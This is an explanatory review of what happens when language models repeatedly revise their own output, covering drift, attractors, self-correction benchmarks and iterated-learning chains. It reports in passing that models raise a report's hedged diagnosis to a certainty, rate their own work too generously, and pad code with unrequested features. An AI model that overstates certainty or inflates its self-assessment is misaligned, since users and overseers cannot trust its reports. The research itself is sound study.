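# Repeated self-revision in language models: which properties of the output keep growing, and which settle

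## What it means for a model to work on its own output

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Most people know it as a chatbot: they type a question and read the answer. But a user or another program can also give the answer back to the model, ask it to improve, shorten or reword the text or make it more convincing, and then do the same with the result. A loop is any process in which a model's output becomes part of its next input, and a round is one pass through the loop. People disagree about what happens over many rounds. The work might get better, settle into a form the model tends to produce, or grow steadily longer, more complicated or more certain in tone.

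Such loops once needed a person to start each pass, but in programming they often no longer do. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a getting-started guide for users of the coding tool Claude Code, covers loops that run until a second model judges that a stated goal has been met, and loops that start on a schedule with no human present. One sample instruction has the tool check a feedback channel every hour for bug reports, fix what it finds and have a judge model review the fixes. Much of the guide's advice is about cost and when to stop.

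### The loop as a formula

Write x(t) for the text after t rounds, so that x(0) is the starting draft. Then

x(t+1) = F(x(t))

where F is the update rule, the fixed combination of model, instruction and sampling settings that turns one version into the next. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, writes the loop in the same way and splits F into two steps: a template wraps the current text in an instruction, and the model responds to the result. A change to either step makes a different F. Tacheny gave one small model the same sentence about music and ran it for 50 rounds under two instructions. Told to make the sentence slightly more fluent, the model stayed near the original meaning. Told to summarise the sentence and then negate it, the model soon produced sentences that had almost nothing to do with music's power to connect people.

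Sampling settings belong in F because a model picks each word partly at random. The same input can therefore produce different outputs, and the differences can grow from round to round. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran pairs of 30-round loops from identical prompts, so only chance could make them differ. In about 35% of the pairs, the two loops finished in different groups of similar texts, which makes a single run weak evidence about an update rule.

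Nobody can plot a text on a graph, so most claims about loops are really claims about a property, meaning anything measurable about an output. If g is the measurement, the quantity to follow is g(x(t)). It may be as simple as a line count. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, study something subtler, the certainty that a text expresses, which they define as a number between 0 and 1. Their opening example is a radiology report that offered a lung disease as one possible explanation of a finding; a model's paraphrase named the disease as the cause. The topic stayed the same and the certainty went up. (They could not read such a number directly off the page, so they had another model compare the two texts and say which sounded surer.)

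Drift is a change in a property over rounds, whether or not anyone asked for it. A fixed point is a text that the update rule returns unchanged, or nearly so. An attractor is a set of similar outputs that loops move towards from different starting points. A text can be a fixed point without being part of an attractor. For example, a model might leave one polished paragraph alone but never turn any other draft into it.

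### What the loop carries forward

The formula leaves open what x contains, and here loops differ a good deal.

In the simplest kind, the model receives the latest draft and the instruction, and its reply overwrites the draft. Kaplanski calls this "replace" mode, and most paraphrasing experiments use it. Later rounds can't consult the original, so whatever one round drops is lost. Once a round removes "possible" from the radiology report, for example, later rounds have only the confident version to work from.

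In a chat, by contrast, the conversation grows with each turn. Woolf (2025), in *write better code*, adapted a 2023 fad for asking ChatGPT to make an image "more" of something, applying the idea to a program. After Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved a small number puzzle in Python, Woolf replied "write better code" four times, and each request included the current program and everything before it. This is Kaplanski's "append" mode. A transcript cannot grow forever, so many systems cut off the oldest part. Kaplanski's main setup kept only the most recent 12,000 characters, and a loop with such a limit eventually drops the start of its transcript.

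Programming agents (models that can edit files and run commands) usually work on files that outlast any conversation. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), by Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, an agent writes a program and then extends it over several checkpoints. Each checkpoint starts in a fresh environment that keeps only the working directory, with no record of the earlier conversation, so the agent has to infer past decisions from the code. Each checkpoint also brings a new specification, so the instruction inside F changes from round to round and the task itself requires some growth in the program.

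A loop can also rewrite the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any user message. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models an empty system prompt and tools for changing it. In each round, the model read the current prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either saved it or declared that no further change was worthwhile. It also left a handover note for the next round. Most runs could run for up to 20 rounds, and Stroganov let one continue to 101. The saved prompt is both the text being revised and part of the update rule for the next revision.

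All of these loops leave the model's weights unchanged. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds. The remaining kind of loop changes them by training a model on text that it or a predecessor wrote. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues gave a model a trait such as superstitious optimism, collected its answers to a set of prompts, trained a model on those answers, and repeated the process. In some of their experiments, every cycle started training from the original model, so only the generated text carried over. In others, training continued from the previous cycle's model, so the altered weights carried over too.

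### Why the model need not know the text is its own

It is tempting to picture the model as an author returning to a manuscript. In the frozen-weight loops nothing of the sort has to happen. A model keeps no private memory of having written a draft; what it has is the text in its input. As Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains to programmers, the interface is stateless: each request must contain the whole conversation so far, and the turns attributed to Claude need not have come from Claude. A programmer can write them by hand. (A newer option, still in testing, lets Anthropic's servers hold the transcript for a few minutes between requests, which saves resending it.)

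Willison (2025), in *Can LLMs write better code if you keep asking them*, concludes about Woolf's experiment that "write better code" amounts to "here is some code, suggest ways to improve it", and that who wrote the code hardly matters. This partly explains why asking again can help, since a reviewer looking at a program afresh often finds something to change. But the reviewer will also find something to change in a program that needed nothing. A model may still respond differently to text in its own style, particularly when scoring it, but it can do so without any memory of writing it.

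### How a property can move

A property can decay towards zero or some other floor, level off, cycle among a few values, or keep growing. The text and its properties need not behave the same way. Tacheny's negation loop never settled on a meaning, but the length of its output had little room to change because the instruction asked for one sentence every time. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated paraphrases tend to resemble the version from two rounds earlier. A sentence can alternate between two wordings of the same length, and a researcher who tracked only length would see no change.

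A little arithmetic shows how small the difference between levelling off and growing can be. Suppose that a property m follows the rule

m(t+1) = a·m(t) + b

and let m be the number of lines in a program. Then a is the factor by which each round scales what is already there, and b is the number of lines it adds regardless. Start with 50 lines and let b be 20.

| Round | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
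|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| 2 | 68 | 90 | 116 |
| 5 | 84 | 150 | 273 |
| 10 | 95 | 250 | 829 |
| 20 | 99 | 450 | 5,651 |

Suppose each round of revision multiplies a program's length by a, then adds b = 20 new lines. With a = 0.8, the model cuts a fifth of the program each round. The cuts get larger as the program grows, until they cancel the additions at b/(1−a) = 20/0.2 = 100 lines. A program that began with 200 lines would shrink to the same length. With a = 1, the model cuts nothing, so the program gains 20 lines a round for as long as the loop runs. With a = 1.2, the model also adds code in proportion to the existing length, so each round's gain is 1.2 times the previous one and growth is geometric.

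The same rule produces the other patterns. If b is 0 and a is 0.8, the program shrinks from 50 to 40 to 32 and so on towards zero. If a is −1 and b is 200, it alternates between 50 and 150 forever. That last case is an odd description of editing, but it resembles a loop that overcorrects, padding a short text and then cutting a long one.

In practice, a and b are not constant, since a model may add freely to a short draft and prune a long one. The rule is still useful, and *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) bases its measurements on it. Perez and colleagues passed 20 starting texts through chains of 50 rounds and fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value at the end of the chain from its value at the start. The line's slope s corresponds to a, with all 50 rounds treated as one step. If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the chain on its own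 output would make the property converge on intercept/(1−s), which they treat as the position of an attractor, with 1−s as its strength. The slope met this condition for every combination of model, task and property they tried, including character count. As a check, they refitted the line using only the first 10 rounds and compared its predictions with the outputs after 50, and the match looked good by eye. The eventual level is still calculated from the fitted line, on the assumption that the line would continue to hold after the experiment stopped.

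### What "without limit" can mean

Some measures cannot grow without limit because their scales have a maximum. A score from 1 to 5 cannot exceed 5, a percentage cannot exceed 100, and the certainty scale that Belem and colleagues define stops at 1. When a measure reaches its maximum, its graph goes flat, although the text may still be changing.

A ratio can also hide growth when its numerator and denominator grow in proportion. Orlanski and colleagues score verbosity as the share of a program's lines that either match known patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines. A program with 400 such lines in 1,000 scores 0.4, and so does one with 4,000 in 10,000, though the second program's maintainers have ten times as many lines to clear out.

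Line and character counts have no built-in upper limit, but real systems cap the length of a response. Stroganov's models, for example, could write at most 8,192 tokens (word fragments) in one response. With a cap, a model can produce only finitely many texts, so no property of the output can grow forever. It is more useful to ask whether growth stops well before the output reaches the cap.

No experiment can show for certain whether a property will keep growing or settle, because every experiment ends. With b at 20 and a at 0.98, the earlier 50-line program gains 19 lines in the first round and still gains about 16 in the tenth, when it reaches 224 lines. On a graph this looks much like the steady growth of a = 1, yet the program will level off at 1,000 lines. A property that seems to have settled may also change later. Under one of Tacheny's settings for what counts as a stable cluster,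 the fluency loop held steady for its first 18 rounds, then moved to a second cluster and stayed there until round 50. Tacheny makes no claim about what would happen after that. When a study reports that a property "keeps growing", this can mean at most that the property was still rising at the last round measured, that the increases showed no sign of shrinking, and that the scale left room for it to rise further.

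### Three views and four questions

One view is that repeated revision improves the work, because each round is another chance to catch an error or find a better approach. A second view is that the text settles, because each update rule tends to produce certain forms, and once the text reaches one of them, further rounds change little or switch between near-equivalents. A third view is that the model's tendencies add up, so a slight preference for firmer claims or more elaborate code, harmless in one answer, makes the claims firmer or the code more elaborate with every round.

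The settling view amounts to predicting that a is below 1 for most properties, and the amplification view to predicting that a is 1 or more for some important ones, at least over the number of rounds people actually run. The improvement view concerns whether the property that changes is the one people wanted to change. All three can be right about the same loop. For example, a program's speed might improve for four rounds and then level off while its length keeps growing.

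Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions about the revision loop. The first is what the model is instructed to do. "Fix any errors" gives a model a reason to stop that "make it more persuasive" does not. The second is who or what scores the result, which may be the model that wrote the text, a different model, a person or a set of tests. If the loop keeps whatever scores highest, scoring mistakes will carry over into the result. The third is what each round carries forward. A model that sees only the last draft cannot recover what an earlier round lost, while one that sees the whole transcript also sees every step it has already taken in one direction. The fourth is whether anyone trains the model on its outputs. If so, a tendency in the text can become part of the model itself and persist when the next user starts a new conversation.

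## The case that repeated revision makes the work better

The view that repeated revision improves the work rests on the fact that finding fault with a draft is often easier than writing a good one. Computer science has an exact version of this difference in the satisfiability problem, or SAT, where a solver must set many variables to true or false so that every clause of a long formula holds. Finding a suitable setting can take a long search, but anyone can check a proposed one by reading through the formula. Some writing tasks are similar. A model that has to fit thirty given words into one sentence may leave a few out, but it can compare the finished sentence with the list once that sentence is in its input.

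A second pass also helps a language model because it writes one token at a time and cannot go back to change earlier ones. If a problem becomes apparent only in the last paragraph, the model cannot fix the first paragraph without revising. Reasoning models do part of this work in advance by writing out trial solutions before they answer. If each round removes more faults than it adds, the work keeps improving, and the gains shrink only because fewer faults remain.

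### Generate, criticise, revise

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned this idea into a loop in which a single model does everything:

1. The model receives a task and writes a first draft.
2. The same model receives the task and the draft, and writes a criticism.
3. If the criticism contains a signal to stop, or the loop has reached its limit (four rounds in the experiments), the latest draft is the result.
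4. Otherwise the model receives the task with all earlier drafts and criticisms, writes a new draft, and returns to step 2.

The prompts included examples of useful criticism, which points to a particular phrase and proposes a change. For a program that added up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the model criticized the loop as slow and suggested the formula n(n+1)/2. Specificity improved the results when ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review. It scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none.

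Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, the average gain was about 20 percentage points. Some of the largest figures need careful interpretation. GPT-4's score for writing dialogue rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but these numbers are shares of a head-to-head vote. The judge preferred the revised reply about three times in four, which doesn't show how much better it was. Besides mathematics, two tasks had automatic measures. Over three rounds, the share of required concepts that the model included in a sentence rose from 29.0% to 40.3%, 46.7% and 49.7%, and the share of programs it managed to speed up rose from 22.0% to 27.0%, 27.9% and 28.8%. More than half of the gain in both tasks came in the first round.

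Mathematics hardly moved: GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's criticism of its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

### Correcting an answer without knowing it is wrong

Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined that failure more closely. They had models answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds, with no hint about whether the first answer was right. Accuracy fell (figures in %):

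| Model and test | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tests, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. Repeated guessing would also raise the score under this method, because the model gets another try whenever its answer is wrong and stops once it is right.

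The rule for program length in the previous section explains both results. Let p be the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that a round fixes, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

p(t+1) = p(t) + f·(1 − p(t)) − d·p(t)

Suppose each round of revision corrects a fraction f of the wrong answers and makes a fraction d of the right answers wrong. If f and d stay constant, accuracy approaches f/(f+d), wherever it started. A strong model that starts above that level gets worse with revision. If revision stops whenever an answer is right, d is zero and accuracy cannot fall.

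Newer models are better at revising their own answers, though how much they gain depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five of them with one round of unaided revision. On SAT problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 74% of its wrong answers and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fixed about 20% of its wrong answers and made about 38% of its right answers wrong. Those rates imply that accuracy would settle at 34%, and the model had started at 35%, so more rounds would not have helped. Averaged over all five models, accuracy rose on every benchmark, so the 2023 verdict no longer holds as a general rule. But the gains were larger on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and smaller for the strongest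 model. On open-ended BBEH questions, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 35.3% to 47.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 80.9% to 82.3%.

Models can also revise habitually. In Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a one-word clue for several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.89.

The rates f and d can change as a loop goes on. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, followed six mostly small models for up to five rounds on two sets of questions, each in a free-text and a multiple-choice version. In free text, early changes often turned wrong answers into right ones. Later changes increasingly did the opposite, as the models edited answers that needed no editing. With multiple choice the models rarely switched at all, so right answers stayed right and wrong ones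 stayed wrong. In both formats accuracy mostly levelled off after one or two rounds. (GPT-3.5 had switched its multiple-choice answers freely in the 2023 tests. There the model had to write out a criticism first, while Rahmani and colleagues only asked for a review of earlier responses, which may explain the difference.)

Even a real gain over the first draft may have little to do with revision. A revision loop generates several responses, and the same number can be used in other ways. Huang and colleagues had copies of a model debate their answers to school maths problems and reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses. Taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%. They also found that some feedback prompts described the task more fully than the original request had. On a version of a task that involves fitting given concepts into a sentence, a better first prompt scored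 81.8% without revision, and Self-Refine's revision prompts then lowered the score to 75.1%.

### "Write better code"

In an experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Woolf measured the code's running time, which does not depend on a model's opinion. The task was to find the difference between the largest and smallest numbers whose digits add up to 30 in a list of a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000. Claude's first program was correct and took 657 milliseconds. Woolf then ran the revision loop twice, once with only the request "write better code" and once with detailed instructions to optimise the program fully and add nothing unnecessary. The table gives speed as a multiple of the first program's.

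| Round | "Write better code" | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| First program | 1 (657 ms) | 59 (11.2 ms) |
| 1 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 65 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 (about 6 ms) | 95 |

With the bare request, Claude first calculated the digit sums once and stored them, and later used a library that compiles Python into fast machine code. After round 3, Woolf thought the returns were diminishing. The next version ran more than twenty times faster than the one before, so stopping at the first dip would have missed nearly all of the gain.

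The faster code had problems. The round 2 version crashed until Woolf fixed it. By round 4, Claude was describing the program as having "enterprise-level features", and the program had gained performance logging, a routine for orderly shutdown and a decorated table of results, none of which the puzzle required.

The detailed instructions produced most of the speedup in the first program, much as a better first prompt had done for Huang and colleagues. They also led to a worse bug. From round 1, Claude used a shortcut that added up hexadecimal digits instead of decimal ones, and the error remained until Woolf pointed it out in round 4. Ranking by speed alone would have put the incorrect program from round 3 above the correct one from round 4.

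These results come from one puzzle, one model and one run of each loop. In a later post about coding agents, Woolf (2026) still advises against open-ended requests. Claude Opus 4.5 turned a long, exact specification for an icon-drawing package into working software on the first attempt, and about ten more prompts, each asking for specific tweaks, completed it. For a music program that runs in a text terminal, which Claude could not see, Woolf found the bugs by hand and Claude fixed them.

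### Twelve rounds of ideas, code and mathematics

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, compared vague and targeted requests on a larger scale. They took 50 tasks each from collections of scientific-idea prompts, data-science programming problems and hard competition mathematics, and ran four models for 12 rounds, counting the first answer as round 1. The vague requests were to improve the work, make it better or refine it. The targeted ones named a direction:

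- for ideas, more novel or more practical
- for code, faster or more readable
- for mathematics, more detail on each step or a different method.

From round 2 onwards, the model received only its previous output and the request, not the original task, which makes this a harsher test than Woolf's.

Repeated revision moved ideas in the direction the prompt asked for. When asked for practicality, Claude Sonnet 4 reached near-perfect scores for feasibility and clarity by round 8. When asked for novelty, it began one run with swarms of tiny sensors that map ocean currents. By round 3, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had raised the idea's originality score from 6 to 9 out of 10 and lowered its feasibility score from 5 to 1. By round 12, Claude was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography.

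Code was most likely to pass its tests at the start. When the request was for speed, 90% of Claude's programs passed in round 1, but pass rates for the stronger models often fell close to zero by round 4. The missing task description probably explains part of this, since a model that cannot see the specification can easily rewrite something the tests depend on. The programs kept changing even after they stopped working, and under vague requests Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length.

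In mathematics, by contrast, most new correct solutions appeared between rounds 8 and 12. Averaged over the different requests, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 6.9% to 40.5%. Requests for more detail produced most of the gain, raising Claude's accuracy to 76% and Llama's to 82%, while requests for a different method often left models below 20%. Llama's higher score with requests for more detail is surprising, and a second judge would help verify it, because Gemini alone checked whether each answer matched the key. Individual runs could also get worse. On one problem, Claude found the right answer in round 3, kept it until round 6, then returned to an earlier wrong answer and defended it through the final round.

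### Finding the fault is harder than fixing it

Real requests for revision are often vague. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, about one request in ten asks for a revision. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares how well models revise when told only to "improve this" and when told what is wrong. It has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including bar-exam essays, university essay questions and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4.1 checks the answer against it after every round. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item. Experts with doctorates judged 96% of a sample of the items appropriate.

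Lee and colleagues gave 34 models up to five rounds, counting the first answer. In one condition the models revised unaided and could stop when they saw fit. In the other, they learned after each round which items they had failed. Pass rates, in %, for six of the models:

| Model | First answer | Round 5, unaided | Round 5, told what to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
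| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

The best unaided result was 31.3%, and no model gained more than 2.6 points. The strict pass mark hides some progress, since an answer that goes from six satisfied items to nine still fails. The high scores in the last column show that a large model can carry out a specific correction, but the hints came from the same list that GPT-4.1 used for marking.

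In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues separated finding faults from fixing them by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without saying which items it had failed. Its pass rate rose from 29.5% to 70.7% in one round, then slowly to 75.8%, so the model could often detect a fault once it knew what counted as one. When models received only half of the checklist as feedback, they fixed what they had been told about and mostly missed the rest.

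Most models ended revision on their own around round 3 or 4, when most of their answers were still failing. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shrank by 70% after the first round, and in a later round of one example it mainly confirmed that the existing solution was consistent. Some fields were exceptions. On law questions, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points unaided.

### Models and tools that check the work

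Models that are poor at finding faults in their own work can be trained to do it better. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, noticed that a model asked to write a proof and then assess it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws. They changed the training reward so that about three quarters of it depended on the proof and a quarter on the accuracy of the model's own assessment. The average quality of the resulting model's proofs rose substantially as the limit on revision attempts was raised, up to eight. The checking model scored these proofs, but human experts marked the contest results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest whose best human entrant scored 90.

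Those contest runs started with 64 candidate proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, so selection contributed to the results as well as revision. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) lists other systems, some of which revise in response to feedback and some of which don't. Huang and Yang reached gold-medal level in 2025 by putting publicly available models in a loop of checking and revising, and Aletheia, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, uses such a loop for research mathematics. Nomos achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam without revising in response to feedback. It wrote many solutions in parallel, scored them and combined them.

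A proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, can fully replace the model's judgement. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) compares ways of translating informal reasoning into a formal language. On the three datasets that left room for improvement, the checker accepted more translations from the paper's revision loop than from choosing among ten separate drafts, the obvious alternative use of the computing time. Self-Refine, which received no feedback from the checker, did significantly worse than Reflexion, another revision method.

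### How soon the gains stop

With a reliable check, most of the improvement usually comes in one to three rounds. *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026) tests using feedback from running an AI agent's skills, which are reusable procedures for tasks, to revise them. The success rate rose from 67.3% to 70.7% after one revision and 76.6% after two, then fell to 75.3% after a third. In *Magenta* (2026), where the proof checker Lean checks the reasoning, a small model needed between one and three rounds on average for competition problems, counting the first attempt, and ten at most. A much larger model never needed more than two.

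Some loops remain useful for longer. *TableSeek* (2026) measures how often models find the right evidence in large collections of tables. One model made nearly all its progress in the first round, another levelled off after five, and a third almost doubled its hit rate over seven, from 0.201 to 0.392. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), three OpenAI reasoning models worked on mathematics with feedback for 50 rounds. On one test they gained 16.7% on average in the first 20 rounds and only 2.2% in the next 30. *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) allows up to 12 rounds of reasoning before the final answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more accurate with more rounds, though the gains could level off, and in programming the gains came on the hard problems.

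Most gains confirmed by an outside check come from fixing definite faults, such as a missing word, a slow calculation or a gap in a proof. For essays and other open-ended work, the evidence relies more on models as judges, and a model may score its own work too generously. *HLER* (2026) describes a system that writes economics papers and revises them in response to its own automated reviewer. Over two or three revisions, the average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10. Clarity improved by 2.1 points and novelty by 0.3.

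## The case that repeated revision settles into a stable form

Most of the gains in the previous section stopped after a few rounds. On the settling view, they stopped because the text had reached a form that further revision barely changes. Part of this view follows from arithmetic and holds for any model, but the rest depends on how models behave.

### Why a bounded loop must repeat itself

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of V tokens and can write at most L of them in one response. There are then V + V² + … + V^L possible responses, which is an enormous but finite number. Suppose also that the loop carries forward only the latest response and that the model always chooses the most probable next token (deterministic decoding), so each text has exactly one successor. If the loop runs for more rounds than there are possible texts, some text must appear twice, and from then on the loop repeats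 the same sequence. It either stays at a fixed point, where the model returns the text unchanged, or cycles forever through two or more texts.

With random sampling, a text has many possible successors, so the loop need not settle on one text. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a language model with a finite vocabulary and context window is equivalent to a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Over the long run, the share of time that such a process spends in each state settles. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) explains that these shares are the same wherever the process begins if it can get from every state to every other and doesn't revisit them on a fixed cycle. If it instead has several sinks, which are states or groups of states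 that it can enter but never leave, the starting point affects where it ends.

So a property such as length can grow forever only if the loop carries forward something that can also grow, like a folder of files or an untruncated transcript. The argument doesn't show that growth stops soon, though. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response, the number of possible responses has more than 42,000 digits. A rule that added one word per round would be consistent with the theorem, and the output would still grow for thousands of rounds.

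The count also assumes that the loop passes on text. Instead of choosing a token, some experimental reasoning methods feed back an average of the numerical codes for all tokens, weighted by probability. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, ran loops of this kind in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the sampling temperature and on a push that Jones added to the model's internal state, a loop either repeated a short text or wandered chaotically, with tiny differences growing from step to step. In one region of settings, 30% of the combinations met the test for chaos, and 74% of a sample of those were still chaotic after 100,000 steps. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, even these loops must repeat eventually, but too late for anyone to observe. Jones points out that ordinary revision, which passes on words,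 is a different system.

### Settling faster than arithmetic requires

If loops settle within a few dozen rounds, the cause must be the model and its instruction, because there are far too many possible texts to make an early repeat inevitable. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky tested this in *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), using short programs that steer an agent around a grid. They had a model alter a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, whether or not it improved the program. For comparison, they used a conventional algorithm that replaced a random part of the same programs with random code.

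The random algorithm produced about 270 different programs per chain, with 143 different structures. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details such as "left" or "right". Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, working from 50 differently worded instructions, produced about 10 structures in its median chain. In one chain it passed through a few programs and then spent most of the 300 steps alternating between two. Both used the same programming language, so a shortage of possible programs can't explain the difference.

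The wording of the instruction had a large and unpredictable effect. When Gurkan and colleagues asked for a program "with a small mutation applied", 30 chains averaged 1.7 structures each. When they asked for "exploratory modifications", the average was 140, about the same as for the random algorithm. Results also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 different programs in a chain, all with one structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on never repeated a program in its most varied chain. The ranking of models is tentative because Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each pairing of model and instruction in that comparison. Still, a single chain of 300 steps without a repeat shows that language models don't always settle quickly.

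### Where a chain of learners ends up

Griffiths and Kalish's main result concerns where a chain settles. They were studying how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. In their model, a learner hears some utterances, the data d, and infers which language, the hypothesis h, produced them. The learner then speaks that language, and the next learner hears the result. All learners share a prior P(h), the probability that they give each language before hearing anything. After hearing d, they update it by Bayes' rule:

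P(h|d) = P(d|h)·P(h) / P(d)

Each learner then picks a language at random with these updated probabilities. Suppose that at some point in the chain the probability that a learner speaks language j is exactly the prior, P(j). The next learner's language follows in three steps:

1. The next learner hears data d with probability Σ P(d|j)·P(j), summed over all languages j. This sum is P(d).
2. Having heard d, the learner picks language i with probability P(d|i)·P(i) / P(d).
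3. The overall probability of picking i is the product of the two, summed over all possible data. P(d) cancels, which leaves P(i)·Σ P(d|i). The probabilities of all possible data under one language add up to 1, so the result is P(i).

Therefore, if one learner's language is distributed according to the prior, the next learner's is too. If the chain can also move between all the languages, then by the result on long-run shares, it approaches the prior from any starting point. This is because the prior influences every learner, while the first learner's data enter the chain only once.

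Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages, here called A and B, that each contain one word. For half of all objects, the word's use is the same in both languages. Each learner observes whether a speaker uses the word for one object, and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time. A has a prior probability of 60%. The first two columns below follow from their formulas for learners who sample a language. The last two are for learners who always choose the more probable language.

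| Learners so far | Sampling, first speaker uses B | Sampling, first speaker uses A | Choosing the likelier, first speaker uses B | Choosing the likelier, first speaker uses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 76% | 53% | 98% |
| 2 | 50% | 66% | 76% | 96% |
| 3 | 56% | 63% | 87% | 96% |
| 5 | 59% | 60% | 94% | 96% |

*Chance that the latest learner speaks A*

For samplers, the chance of A follows the rule m(t+1) = a·m(t) + b from the first section, with a = 0.40, and levels off at 60%, the prior probability of A. Individual chains keep switching between A and B even after this chance levels off. It levels off more slowly when each utterance reveals more. If the languages disagreed about 95% of objects instead of half, a would be 0.76, and a chain that began with B would have only a 44% chance of A after five learners.

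Learners who choose the likelier language also settle, but at about 95%, and would do so with any prior for A between 50% and 95%. So a chain can settle and still exaggerate a mild leaning. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away: A Bayesian Computer Model of Language Change in Communicative Networks* reviews this contrast between the two kinds of learner, along with work on mixed chains, in which the strongest biases tend to dominate.

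### Why language models fit this only loosely

A model revising an essay works from the whole previous text, often with an instruction to keep the meaning, rather than inferring a hidden hypothesis and writing something new from it. Its responses also may not follow Bayes' rule. Perez and colleagues therefore calculate where a measured property would stop changing, without assuming that models have priors in the human sense.

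In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) inferred models' priors from chains in which each prediction shapes the next input, though they acknowledge that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. In one task, a model is told how many of 10 coin flips came up heads and predicts the number in 100 flips. A simulated coin with the predicted bias then supplies the next 10. The chains concentrated at all heads and all tails, as they would if the model's prior were that every coin is completely biased.

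Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose the model repeats the share of heads it has seen, so that 7 heads in 10 flips leads to a prediction of 70 in 100. The next 10 flips will contain 7 heads on average, but chance will move the number up or down. The chain drifts until it reaches 0 or 10 heads, then stays there. A chain that starts at 7 has a 70% chance of ending at 10. GPT-4o-mini's chains matched this pattern, even with the temperature set to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chains centred on one half, whatever the first flips were. When Cui and Yu asked about life expectancy instead, every model's chains reached a similar distribution from different starting ages.

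The coin experiment shows that a loop's end state may not reflect a preference. A loop can settle at an extreme because the extreme is hard to leave, even if no single step favors it. Running the loop from several starting points helps separate the two explanations, because a loop that drifts without a preference ends in different places depending on where it began.

### Ten rounds on a scientific abstract

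Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that ordinary revision settles into a stable form, in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*. They had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from the 2025 proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference, ten times each, giving it only the title and the latest version each time. They did this twice for every abstract, once with the default sampling settings and once at temperature 0, which is meant to make decoding deterministic.

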